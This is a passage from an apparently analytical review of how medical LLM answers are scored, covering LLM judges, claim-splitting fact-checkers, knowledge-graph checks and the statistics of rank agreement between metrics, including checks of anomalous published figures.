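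These figures leave out every answer that the physician or the judge declined to mark. Both had instructions to abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide. The physicians' median abstention rate rose with difficulty, from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges whose verdicts were closest to the physicians', marked all 19,000 answers.

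The judges may still have been right about the answers that physicians skipped. A model may have learned something about every specialty, while a neurologist may have good reason not to mark a question about skin disease. But if a judge never abstains, researchers can't tell from its verdicts which ones a physician should check.

The agreement figures also average over answers from five models, so they can hide a judge's bias towards one of them. Five judges graded their own answers. Four of them accepted 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more of those answers than judges from other model families did, while the fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted 4.4 points fewer. According to the physicians, the top two models were 9.4 points apart, so a bias as large as 16.3 points could have reversed their order.

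### When the reference is too narrow

A judge given a reference answer relies less on its own medical knowledge, but it can penalise a sensible answer for differing from a poor reference. Buskila found an example in MedicationQA, a set of questions about medicines. The question was whether alprazolam, a drug for anxiety, can lower blood pressure. The reference answer was that alprazolam worked as well as captopril, a blood-pressure drug, in emergency patients with very high readings.

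Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered yes and received an average score of 0.83. GPT-4.1-nano answered that doctors don't typically use or recommend alprazolam for high blood pressure, and received 0.04. The two answers don't contradict each other, and many clinicians would probably prefer the second for a patient asking a general question. The judge scored the less cautious answer higher because it was affirmative, like the reference, even though the reference described a much narrower situation.

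Buskila also tested the judge's consistency by having it grade a sample of answers five times each. The intraclass correlation estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the judge's inconsistency. It was 0.94 for 22 answers from MedQuAD, a set of general health questions, and 0.69 for 25 answers from MedicationQA. About 31% of the variation on MedicationQA was therefore noise from the judge.

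Averaging repeated grades would reduce that noise, but it wouldn't have raised the cautious alprazolam answer's score. That score, 0.04, was already an average over ten versions of GPT-4.1-nano's reply, so the judge must have given nearly all of them very low marks.

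## What changes when each claim is checked separately?

Checking each claim separately lets a reader see which statement in an answer failed, which a judge's single grade does not. It also requires several extra design choices, each of which can change the score.

### From an answer to a percentage

Many claim checks follow FActScore, which researchers introduced in 2023 and tested on short biographies written by language models. The procedure has four steps:

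1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each meant to make sense by itself.
2. Software looks for evidence about each claim, for example in medical textbooks. Some versions skip this step and rely on what the next model learned in training.
3. A second model, the verifier, labels each claim true or false.
4. The software calculates the share of claims that passed:

supported-claim share = claims labelled true / all claims in the answer

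This share can't reflect anything the answer leaves out. To measure omissions, researchers need a list of what a good answer must contain, such as the "must have" statements in MedLFQA. Jeong and colleagues calculate two scores from MedLFQA's lists, using formulas from K-QA:

comprehensiveness = "must have" statements that the answer supports / all "must have" statements

hallucination = reference statements that the answer contradicts / all reference statements

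Here the claims come from the reference, and the model's answer serves as the evidence. The difference can reverse a ranking, as two invented models show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 4 | 10 |
| True claims | 4 | 8 |
| Required points covered | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Supported-claim share | 100% | 80% |
| Comprehensiveness | 40% | 100% |

Model A scores higher on truth and Model B on coverage, and researchers have used the word "factuality" for both. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of claims that are supported, while Jeong and colleagues use it for comprehensiveness minus hallucination. Which model a patient should prefer depends largely on what B's two false claims are. A wrong drug dose could do much more harm than a wrong approval date, but both formulas weight every claim equally.

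The original FActScore software penalizes any answer with fewer than ten claims, which would lower Model A's score but not Model B's. Huang and colleagues removed this penalty to compare splitting methods fairly.

### Contradictions that look like omissions

The hallucination formula counts only errors that contradict a reference statement. Jeong and colleagues quote an answer from a model they had trained, according to which the antidepressant Lexapro raises "the level of shrill in the brain" and prevents the breakdown of serotonin. The first claim is nonsense and the second describes a different class of antidepressant, yet the answer scored 88.92 out of 100 for factuality. Neither error counts against the answer unless a reference statement deals with how the drug works.

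The published hallucination scores also look wrong. An answer that doesn't mention a reference statement neither supports nor contradicts it, so comprehensiveness and hallucination should usually add up to well under 100%. Jeong and colleagues report both scores for five open models on five subsets of MedLFQA, and in all 25 cases the two add up to between 99.0% and 105.5%. By these scores, BioMistral's answers about medicines contradicted 87.9% of the reference statements, which is implausibly high.

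The most likely explanation is that the software counted most omissions as contradictions. For this step, the team saved money by using BioBERT, a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another. If BioBERT did count omissions this way, the short Saxenda reply that covers two of the five required instructions would score about −27 instead of 40.

Comprehensiveness and hallucination also rank the five models in the same order on every subset. The "factuality" rankings on MedLFQA therefore reflect almost only coverage.

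### How to split medical advice

Biographies consist mostly of plain statements about one person, but medical advice is full of conditions, suggestions and reassurance. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reply said that the doctors may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare or uncommon. FActScore's method extracted the claims "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", though the reply had asserted neither. If a verifier marks these claims false, the reply's score drops because of an extraction error.

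To measure the effect, the team took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public. Llama 3.1 405B added explanations and sympathy to the doctors' replies, under instructions not to change the advice. The team then split these answers into claims in three ways. FActScore's instructions use biographies as examples, while the team's own instructions for MedScore use medical answers. VeriScore uses a model trained specifically for splitting. The last four columns give the average share of claims supported by each source of evidence.

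| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Valid claims in a sample | GPT-4o's own knowledge | OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | The doctor's reply | Retrieved medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 32.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 70.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 81.9% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 65.2% |

The answers are the same in every row, but their scores range from 32% to 95%. VeriScore's scores are high partly because it checks very little. It found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, and the researchers left those answers out of its average. The counts of valid claims come from only three answers, which two people checked by hand.

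Huang and colleagues scored a second set of answers, written by members of the public on Yahoo! Answers, but didn't rank models. With MedScore's splitting and GPT-4o as the verifier, the Yahoo answers scored 11 points higher than the doctor-based ones (81.7% to 70.5%). With OpenBioLLM, a medically trained model, as the verifier, the doctor-based answers scored about 3 points higher. The two sets respond to different questions, so these scores aren't a fair comparison of doctors and the public, but they show that changing only the verifier can reverse the order of two sets of answers.

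### What counts as evidence

Each source of evidence in the table also tests something slightly different. Checking an answer against the doctor's reply measures how faithful the answer is to that reply. A claim such as "I spoke to your doctor" can pass because it appears in the reply, even though no medical source could confirm it.

Checking claims against retrieved texts comes closer to measuring truth, but the result depends on the search. Huang and colleagues found that true claims failed mainly because the search turned up no relevant passage. They removed Wikipedia from the collection after searches returned its plot summaries of medical films and television programmes.

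*FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) shows the effect on rankings more clearly. It tested six models on four tasks, in one of which the models answered 1,130 biomedical questions from memory. One verifier was GPT-4o mini, prompted to reason step by step, and the other was DeBERTa, a much smaller model that decides whether one text implies another. Both first checked the claims against extracts from research papers that experts had chosen for each question, then used Wikipedia to check the claims that had failed. The table gives the percentage of claims supported, with ranks in brackets.

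| Model | GPT-4o mini, extracts only | GPT-4o mini, extracts then Wikipedia | DeBERTa, extracts then Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 85.4 (1) | 93.0 (2) | 37.8 (3) |
| Mistral 7B | 80.9 (2) | 92.1 (3) | 33.2 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 (3) | 79.3 (6) | 36.7 (4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.1 (4) | 80.1 (5) | 31.5 (6) |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5 (5) | 95.8 (1) | 51.4 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.3 (6) | 90.9 (4) | 47.7 (2) |

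Adding Wikipedia without changing the verifier moved GPT-4o mini from fifth place to first. The rankings with and without Wikipedia are almost unrelated (tau = 0.07). Changing the verifier but keeping the evidence gives a tau of 0.47. GPT-4o mini graded its own answers in the first two columns, but a preference for them can't fully explain its first place, since it also ranked first with DeBERTa as the verifier.

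Some of the movement may be unrelated to evidence. Afzal and colleagues also ran standard FActScore on Wikipedia alone, and 41.4% of GPT-4o mini's claims were supported. The extracts supported 44.5%. Even if there were no overlap between the two sets of claims, the total would be 85.9%, below the 95.8% in the table. The two Wikipedia checks must therefore have differed, perhaps in which articles they retrieved or how they scored short answers.

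Eight people with medical backgrounds rated the correctness of 80 texts, 20 from each task, on a scale of 1 to 100. The answers written from memory averaged 62.7. On the same sample, GPT-4o mini judged 88.2% of claims to be supported, compared with 31.6% for DeBERTa and 71.3% for standard FActScore. The paper recommends counting a claim as true only if both verifiers accept it, because this gave a score close to the human average on summaries (83.5 against 84.0), although that comparison is only between averages. For the answers from memory, the combined score was 31.3, half the human average.

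### Larger units

Splitting an answer into smaller claims can hide a false connection between them. Suppose an answer says that aspirin is unsafe for a child with a virus because it thins the blood. Aspirin is unsafe for such a child, and it does thin the blood, so both claims pass. But the real danger is Reye's syndrome, so the answer gives the wrong reason, and this error goes unchecked because the splitter drops the "because" when it separates the claims.

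In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested a coarser split. They started with 276 answers that other researchers had divided into 5,755 claims, which physicians had labelled true or false. Six annotators grouped the claims into 2,524 "snippets", for instance by keeping a diagnosis with the findings supporting it. Six language models then judged the single claims and the snippets without seeing the question or the rest of the answer.

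The researchers measured success by F1 on false units, which combines the share of false units that a verifier flags with the share of flagged units that are false. Grouping raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.431 for GPT-5.4 and also improved it for the other five verifiers. The comparison isn't exact, because grouping changes both the number of units and how many are false, which affects F1. Better wording also explains some of the gain. Rewriting single claims to be clearer, without grouping them, recovered about a quarter of the improvement on claims that belonged together.

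Grouping by hand is too slow for routine use, and automatic grouping worked reliably only with the strongest verifier, GPT-5.4, which kept nearly all its gain at 0.429. GPT-4o fell from 0.344 on single claims to 0.301 on automatic snippets, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.316 to 0.235. A different automatic method, which skips the single claims and writes snippets directly, raised both models' scores, but not to their single-claim levels. Grouping made little difference on a dataset of one-sentence health claims because there was hardly anything to group.

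Even the best of these results is low. If a verifier with an F1 of 0.43 had equal precision and recall, it would miss 57% of the false units, and 57% of the units it flagged as false would be wrongly flagged. Letting GPT-5.4 search the web and PubMed barely helped, raising F1 on a held-out set from 0.491 to 0.497. It reached 0.552 only by leaving 39% of the units unjudged.

Some errors also depend on the patient. The annotators labelled every snippet twice, once as a general statement and once for the specific patient or question, and the two labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%). A verifier given only the snippet cannot detect advice that is sound in general but wrong for the patient.

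### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

The methods so far rely mostly on language models, whose mistakes can enter at every step. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, a method that replaces the verifier with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts. The graph, UMLS, has 3.4 million medical concepts and more than 23 million links.

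GPT-4o first turns an answer into triplets, such as "dry cough – symptom of – bronchiectasis". The software matches both concepts to the graph and finds the shortest path between them, which may pass through other concepts. It scores the claim as follows:

claim score = S / (c1 + c2 + … + cm)

S is the average cosine similarity between the relation in the claim ("symptom of") and the relations along the path. Each c is the penalty for one link. The penalty is smaller if the link's relation often occurs with the claimed relation in the graph, and larger if the link leads through a very general, heavily connected concept. Long or roundabout paths therefore get low scores. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores and ranges from −1 to 1.

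Zhou and colleagues compared FAITH with other metrics in three ways. They first scored answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on four sets of medical questions. FAITH scores showed statistically significant differences between all five models. Average ROUGE-L and BERTScore results were similar for all five, and FActScore results didn't separate Llama 3.1 8B from GPT-4o mini on one set. But this is weak evidence that FAITH measures factuality, since answer length might separate the models just as well.

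Next, GPT-4o paraphrased each answer ten times. The researchers divided the standard deviation of each answer's scores by their mean, which gave an average of 0.014 for FAITH and 0.910 for BLEU. This comparison favors FAITH because the paraphrases kept the medical terms and relationships, which are all that FAITH uses. Also, BLEU scores for free text are often close to zero, so even small changes are large relative to the mean.

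Finally, 20 British clinicians rated answers to 16 questions. FAITH's scores correlated at 0.696 with their ratings, the highest of any metric tested, and BLEU's at 0.081. Each clinician rated five answers and each answer had at least two raters, so the sample can't have exceeded 50 answers. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official answer key, and the clinicians rated the official answers highest and Llama's lowest. Part of a metric's correlation could come just from ranking the three sources in the same order.

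FAITH leaves out any claim with a concept it can't find in the graph. A claim about an invented drug would probably drop out of the average instead of counting as false, so making it might not lower a model's score. The similarity score S may also be unreliable, because "treats" and "is contraindicated for" could have similar embeddings, just as "5 mg" and "50 mg" do. The five models stayed in the same order when the team switched to two other graphs, although performance got worse when they deleted a fifth of the concepts or added false links.

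### When verification errors change a ranking

Any verifier makes mistakes, but not every mistake changes how models rank. Suppose 5% of one model's claims are unsupported and 20% of another's. A verifier catches 60% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the supported ones. The measured error rates are then 12.5% and 20%, so the gap is smaller than the true one but the order is right. Now suppose the first model paraphrases its sources more, and the verifier wrongly rejects 25% of its supported claims. Its measured error rate rises to about 27%, and it ranks below the second model despite making fewer unsupported claims.

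*Verify with Caution* provides evidence of this kind of bias in general text. The paper tested five verifiers, including GPT-4-turbo and the small specialised model Bespoke-7B, on 11 datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supported each claim. The verifiers tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the document. They also tended to accept unsupported claims that copied most of the document's wording, including about half of those in summaries and long answers.

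GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B had nearly the same average accuracy as verifiers, but they often rejected different claims. The paper used 14 datasets, counting the four parts of one divided dataset separately. On five of the 14, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. A developer who read the rejected claims to find a model's weaknesses could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the verifier.

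The estimated error rates were also often far off. In one set of interview summaries, people found that 19.2% of one system's claims lacked support. The estimate was 6.3% with GPT-4-turbo and 31.4% with another verifier, MiniCheck-RoBERTa. The gap widened when a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole summary. People then failed 49.0% of the summaries, compared with 19.2% using GPT-4-turbo and 78.8% using MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

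Rankings were more reliable than these percentages. On six datasets with six systems each, GPT-4-turbo's rankings had an average tau of 0.84 with human rankings, or about one reversed pair in fifteen. Bespoke-7B averaged 0.67, and another MiniCheck model had the lowest result on any single dataset, at 0.33.

The verifiers were less reliable at identifying whether a gap between two systems was statistically significant. On eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo got this wrong for 26% of pairs on average and Bespoke-7B for 20%, either by missing a significant difference or by finding one where the human labels showed none. But when the human labels showed a significant difference, no verifier found one in the opposite direction.

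## How much of the disagreement is noise or faulty measurement?

A low tau between two metrics may mean that they measure different things, but it can also come from too few models, too few questions, or a fault in the models' runs or the scoring software. The published scores are detailed enough to roughly check each of these other explanations.

### Too few models

If two rankings are unrelated, every order of the models in one is equally likely, whatever their order in the other. Tau then averages zero, but a single value can fall well above or below that. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives its standard deviation for n models:

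standard deviation of tau = √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

Valz and McLeod derive this formula in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*. We list the models in the order of one ranking and, for each model, count the disagreeing pairs it forms with models above it, meaning those that the other ranking places below it. If the rankings are unrelated, these counts are independent, and the count for the model in position j is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to j − 1, so its variance is (j² − 1)/12. The variances add up to n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72, which is the variance of Q, the total number of disagreeing pairs. Tau equals 1 − 4Q/(n(n − 1)), and the formula follows.

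For unrelated rankings of twelve models, Q averages 33 out of 66 with a standard deviation of 7.3, which gives tau a standard deviation of 0.22. About 95% of such rankings therefore have a tau within 0.43 (1.96 standard deviations) of zero. This calculation assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which is reasonable for more than ten models. For fewer, it's safer to count the possible orders. The last column gives the distance from zero that fewer than 5% of unrelated rankings would reach.

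| Models | Standard deviation of tau | Distance from zero needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 18 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 29 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The near-zero taus between perplexity, the judge and ROUGE-L on CareQA-Open and MedText are all well within the range that chance could produce with twelve models. The tau of 0.33 between ROUGE-L and BERTScore on CareQA-Open looks like modest agreement but is also within that range, while the 0.83 between the same two metrics on MedText is too high to be chance.

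A near-zero tau means that no agreement was detected, but some may still exist. Suppose the true tau between two metrics, measured across a very large population of models, is 0.3. If scores are normally distributed, a sample of twelve models would give a tau above 0.43 only about a quarter of the time, so most studies of that size would fail to detect the agreement. Strong agreement is much easier to detect. If the true tau were 0.5, a sample of twelve would almost never give a value as low as the −0.12 found between perplexity and the judge on CareQA-Open.

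The range for twelve models is probably a little too narrow, because the formula treats the models as unrelated. Models from one family tend to rank near each other, and the twelve include two Yi models, two Phi models and several relatives of Llama and Mistral. Only adding models, preferably from different families, would narrow the range; adding questions wouldn't.

### Too few questions

The number of questions affects how reliable each model's score is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise:

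total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

The second part exists because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, warns that two runs of one model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two models. Researchers can reduce this part by averaging over repeated answers, but they can reduce the first part only by adding more questions.

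Buskila had five models answer 50 questions from MedQuAD and 50 from MedicationQA ten times each, then averaged over the 500 answers per model on each dataset. Ten answers to the same question share its difficulty, so the 500 answers aren't independent. To get 95% intervals, Buskila resampled whole questions 1,000 times and recalculated the averages. Resampling single answers could have made the intervals up to 3.2 times too narrow (the square root of ten). Such errors seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

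| Model | ROUGE-L, MedQuAD | Judge, MedQuAD | ROUGE-L, MedicationQA | Judge, MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.165 (0.146–0.182) | 0.733 (0.656–0.798) | 0.133 (0.116–0.150) | 0.760 (0.662–0.847) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 (0.154–0.189) | 0.565 (0.480–0.643) | 0.134 (0.118–0.149) | 0.600 (0.507–0.696) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 (0.133–0.160) | 0.580 (0.477–0.669) | 0.121 (0.106–0.137) | 0.735 (0.646–0.816) |
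| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.155 (0.140–0.172) | 0.452 (0.369–0.545) | 0.127 (0.112–0.143) | 0.640 (0.539–0.731) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.151 (0.137–0.166) | 0.460 (0.371–0.554) | 0.110 (0.095–0.123) | 0.680 (0.573–0.781) |

The tau between ROUGE-L and the judge is 0 on MedQuAD and −0.2 on MedicationQA. With five models, only identical or exactly reversed rankings would be distinguishable from chance, so these values are very weak evidence about whether the two metrics agree. Comparing individual pairs of models is more informative.

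On MedQuAD, Llama 3.1 8B ranks first of the five models by ROUGE-L and Gemma 3 12B ranks last, but the judge scores Gemma slightly higher than Llama. Their judge intervals almost coincide, so the judge scores don't show which model is better. The ROUGE-L gap is better supported. The two ROUGE-L intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a significant difference. The gap of 0.025 is about 2.2 times its standard error, estimated here from the published intervals as if the models had answered different questions.

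On MedicationQA, by contrast, Gemma leads by 0.135 in judge score, or about 2.1 standard errors, while Llama leads by only 0.013 in ROUGE-L, or 1.2 standard errors. By the same calculation, no two of the five models differ significantly in opposite directions on the two metrics in either dataset. Fifty questions are too few to show that the conflict between the rankings is real.

Buskila's paper interprets overlapping intervals inconsistently. It treats MedGemma and Gemma 3 4B as indistinguishable because their intervals overlap, but it treats the larger Gemma's lead over the smaller one as real even though those intervals overlap too.

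### Why pair the questions?

Buskila's models all answered the same questions, which allows a stronger test than comparing two separate intervals. Suppose model A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three questions and model B scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0. Each model's scores vary a lot, so each average has a wide interval. But A beats B by exactly 0.1 every time, and a test on the three differences would pick that up. In general:

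variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when both models tend to do worse on the same questions, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy than one would estimate from their separate intervals. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models at around 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired test and 8 points in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

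In a paired test, the ROUGE-L gap of 0.013 on MedicationQA would be significant if the correlation between Llama's and Gemma's scores across questions were above roughly 0.65. The judge's gap of 0.015 on MedQuAD would need a correlation of almost exactly 1, which isn't realistic. Buskila's judge also failed to return a readable score for 5.2% of the MedQuAD answers, and the averages exclude those answers. If the failures were spread evenly, each model would be missing about 26 scores, which could easily reverse the order of these two models.

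Researchers who compare many models also have to allow for the number of comparisons. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so about three pairs would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level even if all twelve models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to several models at once. McKinney and colleagues note that even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large sample, so a clear rank difference may not matter to a patient.

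### Does the conflict survive with thousands of questions?

CareQA-Open has 2,769 questions, so Arias-Duart and colleagues could measure each model's average much more precisely. Counting a pair of models as clearly separated when the gap between them is more than twice its standard error, calculated from the published standard errors by treating the two models' scores as independent, the judge separates 62 of the 66 pairs and ROUGE-L separates 58. Both metrics separate 54 pairs, and they rank 25 of those in opposite orders.

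If the standard errors are right, having too few questions might explain a few of the gaps, but not 25 conflicts over clearly separated pairs of models. However, 18 of the 25 involve Mistral-7B or Mixtral-8x7B, the two models with questionable ROUGE-L scores.

### Odd values on CareQA-Open

Mistral-7B's average ROUGE-L on CareQA-Open is 0.098, with a standard error of 0.008. ROUGE-L scores lie between 0 and 1, so with that average, the standard error over the full set of 2,769 questions can't exceed 0.0057. A standard error of 0.008 is possible only if the average covers fewer than about 1,600 questions. Mixtral's standard error, 0.007, is also too large for the full set.

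Perhaps the software skipped blank or unreadable answers when it calculated ROUGE-L, while the judge marked them as failures. That would explain why both models have high ROUGE-L scores but low judge scores. This is only a guess, but the next table shows how much of the disagreement between metrics depends on these models. The third column leaves out Llama3-Med42-8B, which has a different anomaly.

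| Pair of metrics | All twelve models | Without Med42 | Without Mistral-7B and Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word perplexity and judge | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Judge and ROUGE-L | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| Word perplexity and ROUGE-L | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

On CareQA-Open, the judge and ROUGE-L agree moderately when Mistral-7B and Mixtral are excluded, with a tau of 0.51, which is just large enough to distinguish from chance with ten models. This result warrants caution, because choosing which models to drop after seeing the scores makes agreement easy to find. On MedText, dropping the same two models raises the tau only from −0.03 to 0.16. Still, the near-zero tau between the judge and ROUGE-L on CareQA-Open is much less secure than it first appears. Perplexity's disagreement with the judge is more robust, since it remains in all three columns.

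Med42's BERTScore on CareQA-Open is anomalously low at 0.293. The other eleven models score between 0.660 and 0.841, and Med42 scores 0.865 on MedText. Blank answers could be responsible here too. According to Repro's *Zhang et al. (2020)*, a guide to one version of the BERTScore software, that version gives an empty text a score of 0. If Med42's other answers averaged about 0.83, roughly two-thirds of its answers would have to be blank to produce 0.293. The low score is fair if the model failed to answer, but any blanks could equally have come from the way the researchers ran it.

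BERTScore and ROUGE-L both rank Med42 last, which makes the two metrics look more in agreement. Without Med42, their tau on CareQA-Open falls from 0.33 to 0.20.

The paper's judge scores also probably contain a copying error. Med42 has the same score and standard error (0.138 ± 0.062) on a summarisation dataset and a note-writing dataset. Every other model's standard error on the summarisation data is 0.005, so Med42's note-writing result was probably copied into the summarisation cell by mistake.

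### Perplexities in the millions

The strangest values are the word perplexities on OLAPH, the MedLFQA questions. Eight of the twelve models score between 5.6 and 12.3. The other four score 14,513 (Llama-3.1-8B), 15,947 (Llama-3.1-70B), 218,855 (Yi-1.5-34B) and 8,992,824 (Mixtral).

These four models don't generally have trouble predicting medical text. On MEDIQA2019, another set of health questions, their perplexities range from 2.9 to 8.1, and Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral have the two lowest of all twelve models. A fault in the OLAPH runs is much more likely than a real weakness that appears on one dataset, though the paper doesn't identify a cause.

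The tau of 0.24 between perplexity and ROUGE-L on OLAPH covers eleven models, including three of these four (Llama-3.1-70B was already missing). The table shows the eight models left after dropping those three.

| Model | Word perplexity (rank) | ROUGE-L (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 5.6 (1) | 0.221 (2) |
| Phi-3-mini | 6.0 (2) | 0.177 (7) |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9 (3) | 0.240 (1) |
| BioMistral-MedMNX | 7.1 (4) | 0.166 (8) |
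| Llama3-Med42-8B | 7.2 (5) | 0.185 (5) |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.4 (6) | 0.200 (4) |
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | 10.0 (7) | 0.183 (6) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 12.3 (8) | 0.203 (3) |

These eight models make 28 pairs. The two metrics rank 14 pairs in the same order and 14 in the opposite order, so tau is 0. With all eleven models, the counts are 34 and 21, and tau is 13/55, or 0.24. The increase comes mostly from Mixtral and Llama-3.1-8B, which have the two lowest ROUGE-L scores and extreme perplexities.

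So the extreme values hid some of the disagreement on OLAPH rather than creating it. But the recalculation can't show whether the remaining eight perplexities are correct or where the three dropped models belong, and with eight models even a tau of 0.6 could be chance. If the ROUGE-L scores are right, the tau for all eleven models could be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.45, depending on the true perplexities of the dropped three. Even 0.45 would be just inside the range expected for unrelated rankings of eleven models.

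MedText's perplexities (7.4 to 14.1) and BERTScores contain no such outliers, but its taus between perplexity, the judge and ROUGE-L are also close to zero. Obvious faults therefore can't account for all of the disagreement.

### Missing chat templates

Arias-Duart and colleagues deliberately left each model's chat template (its turn markers) out of every run. This choice may have had effects similar to those of a measurement fault. Without its markers, a chat model might stop at once, continue the question or ramble, and the omission probably affects some models more than others.

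The missing templates can't by themselves explain why two metrics rank the same written answers differently, but they could widen the disagreement by producing more odd answers, which metrics treat differently. For example, a judge may fail a correct answer that runs on into an invented second question, while ROUGE-L only loses some precision. The paper doesn't report scores with templates, so their effect on the taus is unknown.

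### Rewording and repeated answers

Arias-Duart and colleagues also tested how much each metric's scores vary for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities. They had the language model Qwen2.5-72B reword answers to the MEDIQA2019 questions several times without changing the meaning, then scored every version. The ROUGE scores varied least, and the judge's scores varied most, followed by those from BLEURT and BERTScore. The researchers suggest that medical terms such as drug names survive rewording, which keeps the word overlap measured by ROUGE high, and that punctuation and formatting affect the judge's scores.

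Surprisingly, scores based on exact words resist rewording better than scores based on meaning, but the way the researchers scaled the results may be partly responsible. They divided each metric's variance by its range. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the range by ten but the variance by a hundred, so the scaled variance would rise tenfold even though the metric was no less stable. On MEDIQA2019, this scaling favours ROUGE-L, because the models' average ROUGE-L scores run only from 0.110 to 0.159, against 0.087 to 0.365 for the judge.

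For the second test, each model answered every CareQA-Open question eleven times, with some randomness in word choice. Perplexity was perfectly consistent because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Among the other metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-2 gave the most consistent scores, and BLEURT and the judge gave the least consistent. BLEU had little room to vary, since the models' averages on this dataset are all below 0.01.

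Perplexity's result shows why a stable metric isn't necessarily a valid one. A metric that gave every answer 0.5 would pass both tests perfectly and be useless. A good metric's score should stay the same when only the wording changes, but it should change when one answer gives the right dose and another gives the wrong one. The repeated-answer test can't distinguish these cases, because nobody checked whether the eleven answers meant the same thing. Some of the judge's inconsistency may therefore be correct marking of answers that differed in meaning, though some is probably noise, which Buskila found when a different judge graded the same answers repeatedly.

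Buskila tried to separate wording from meaning. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes their word choice less random, yet 76 to 99% of their answers were unique, depending on the model. The average BERTScore between a model's ten answers to the same question was 0.94 to 0.97. Buskila concludes that the models mostly repeated the same content in different words. That may well be true, but BERTScore is weak evidence for it, because two answers that differ only in the dose would also score very high.

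## Which metric agrees best with clinicians, and does that settle it?

In studies, the metric that agrees best with medical experts is usually a strong general-purpose judge with a good reference answer. Its lead over BERTScore can be large or disappear, depending on what the experts rated and where the reference came from.

Most of the evidence comes from six studies. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected 16,041 expert judgments of answers in English and Chinese, many of them to questions about photographs of wounds or skin conditions. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to rate answers about four related diseases of the lymphatic system. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, by Soni and Demner-Fushman, covers questions about hospital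 stays.

The other three papers cover more than patients' questions. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested models' explanations on MedThink-Bench, a set of hard exam questions. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared a jury of three judge models with clinicians. *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation* (Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues, 2024) used answers from BioASQ, a yearly biomedical question-answering competition.

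| Study | Task | Models and answers | Raters | Quality rated | Level of agreement | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yim and colleagues (English sets) | Patients' questions | 3 models on two of the three sets; 233 to 300 answers per set | Mostly two doctors per answer | Overall quality | Answers | Tau: best judge 0.37 to 0.43, BERTScore 0.18 to 0.38, ROUGE-L 0.10 to 0.18 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rare diseases | 6 models, 150 answers | 3 specialists | Accuracy | Answers | Spearman: GPT-4 judge 0.758, BERTScore 0.406, ROUGE-L 0.325 |
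| Zhou, Xie and colleagues | Explaining exam answers | 12 models, 500 questions | 10 medical experts | Reasoning steps covered | Answers | Pearson: judge with expert rationales 0.68 to 0.87, without them 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Soni and Demner-Fushman | Hospital stays | 28 systems, 2,800 answers | 3 medical students per answer | Three qualities, rated separately | Models | Tau: BERTScore up to 0.56; no judge tested |
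| Bedi and colleagues | Clinical notes and patients' questions | 9 models in the benchmark, 56 outputs rated | 20 clinicians | Accuracy, completeness and clarity combined | Answers | Intraclass correlation: jury 0.47, BERTScore 0.44, ROUGE-L 0.36 |
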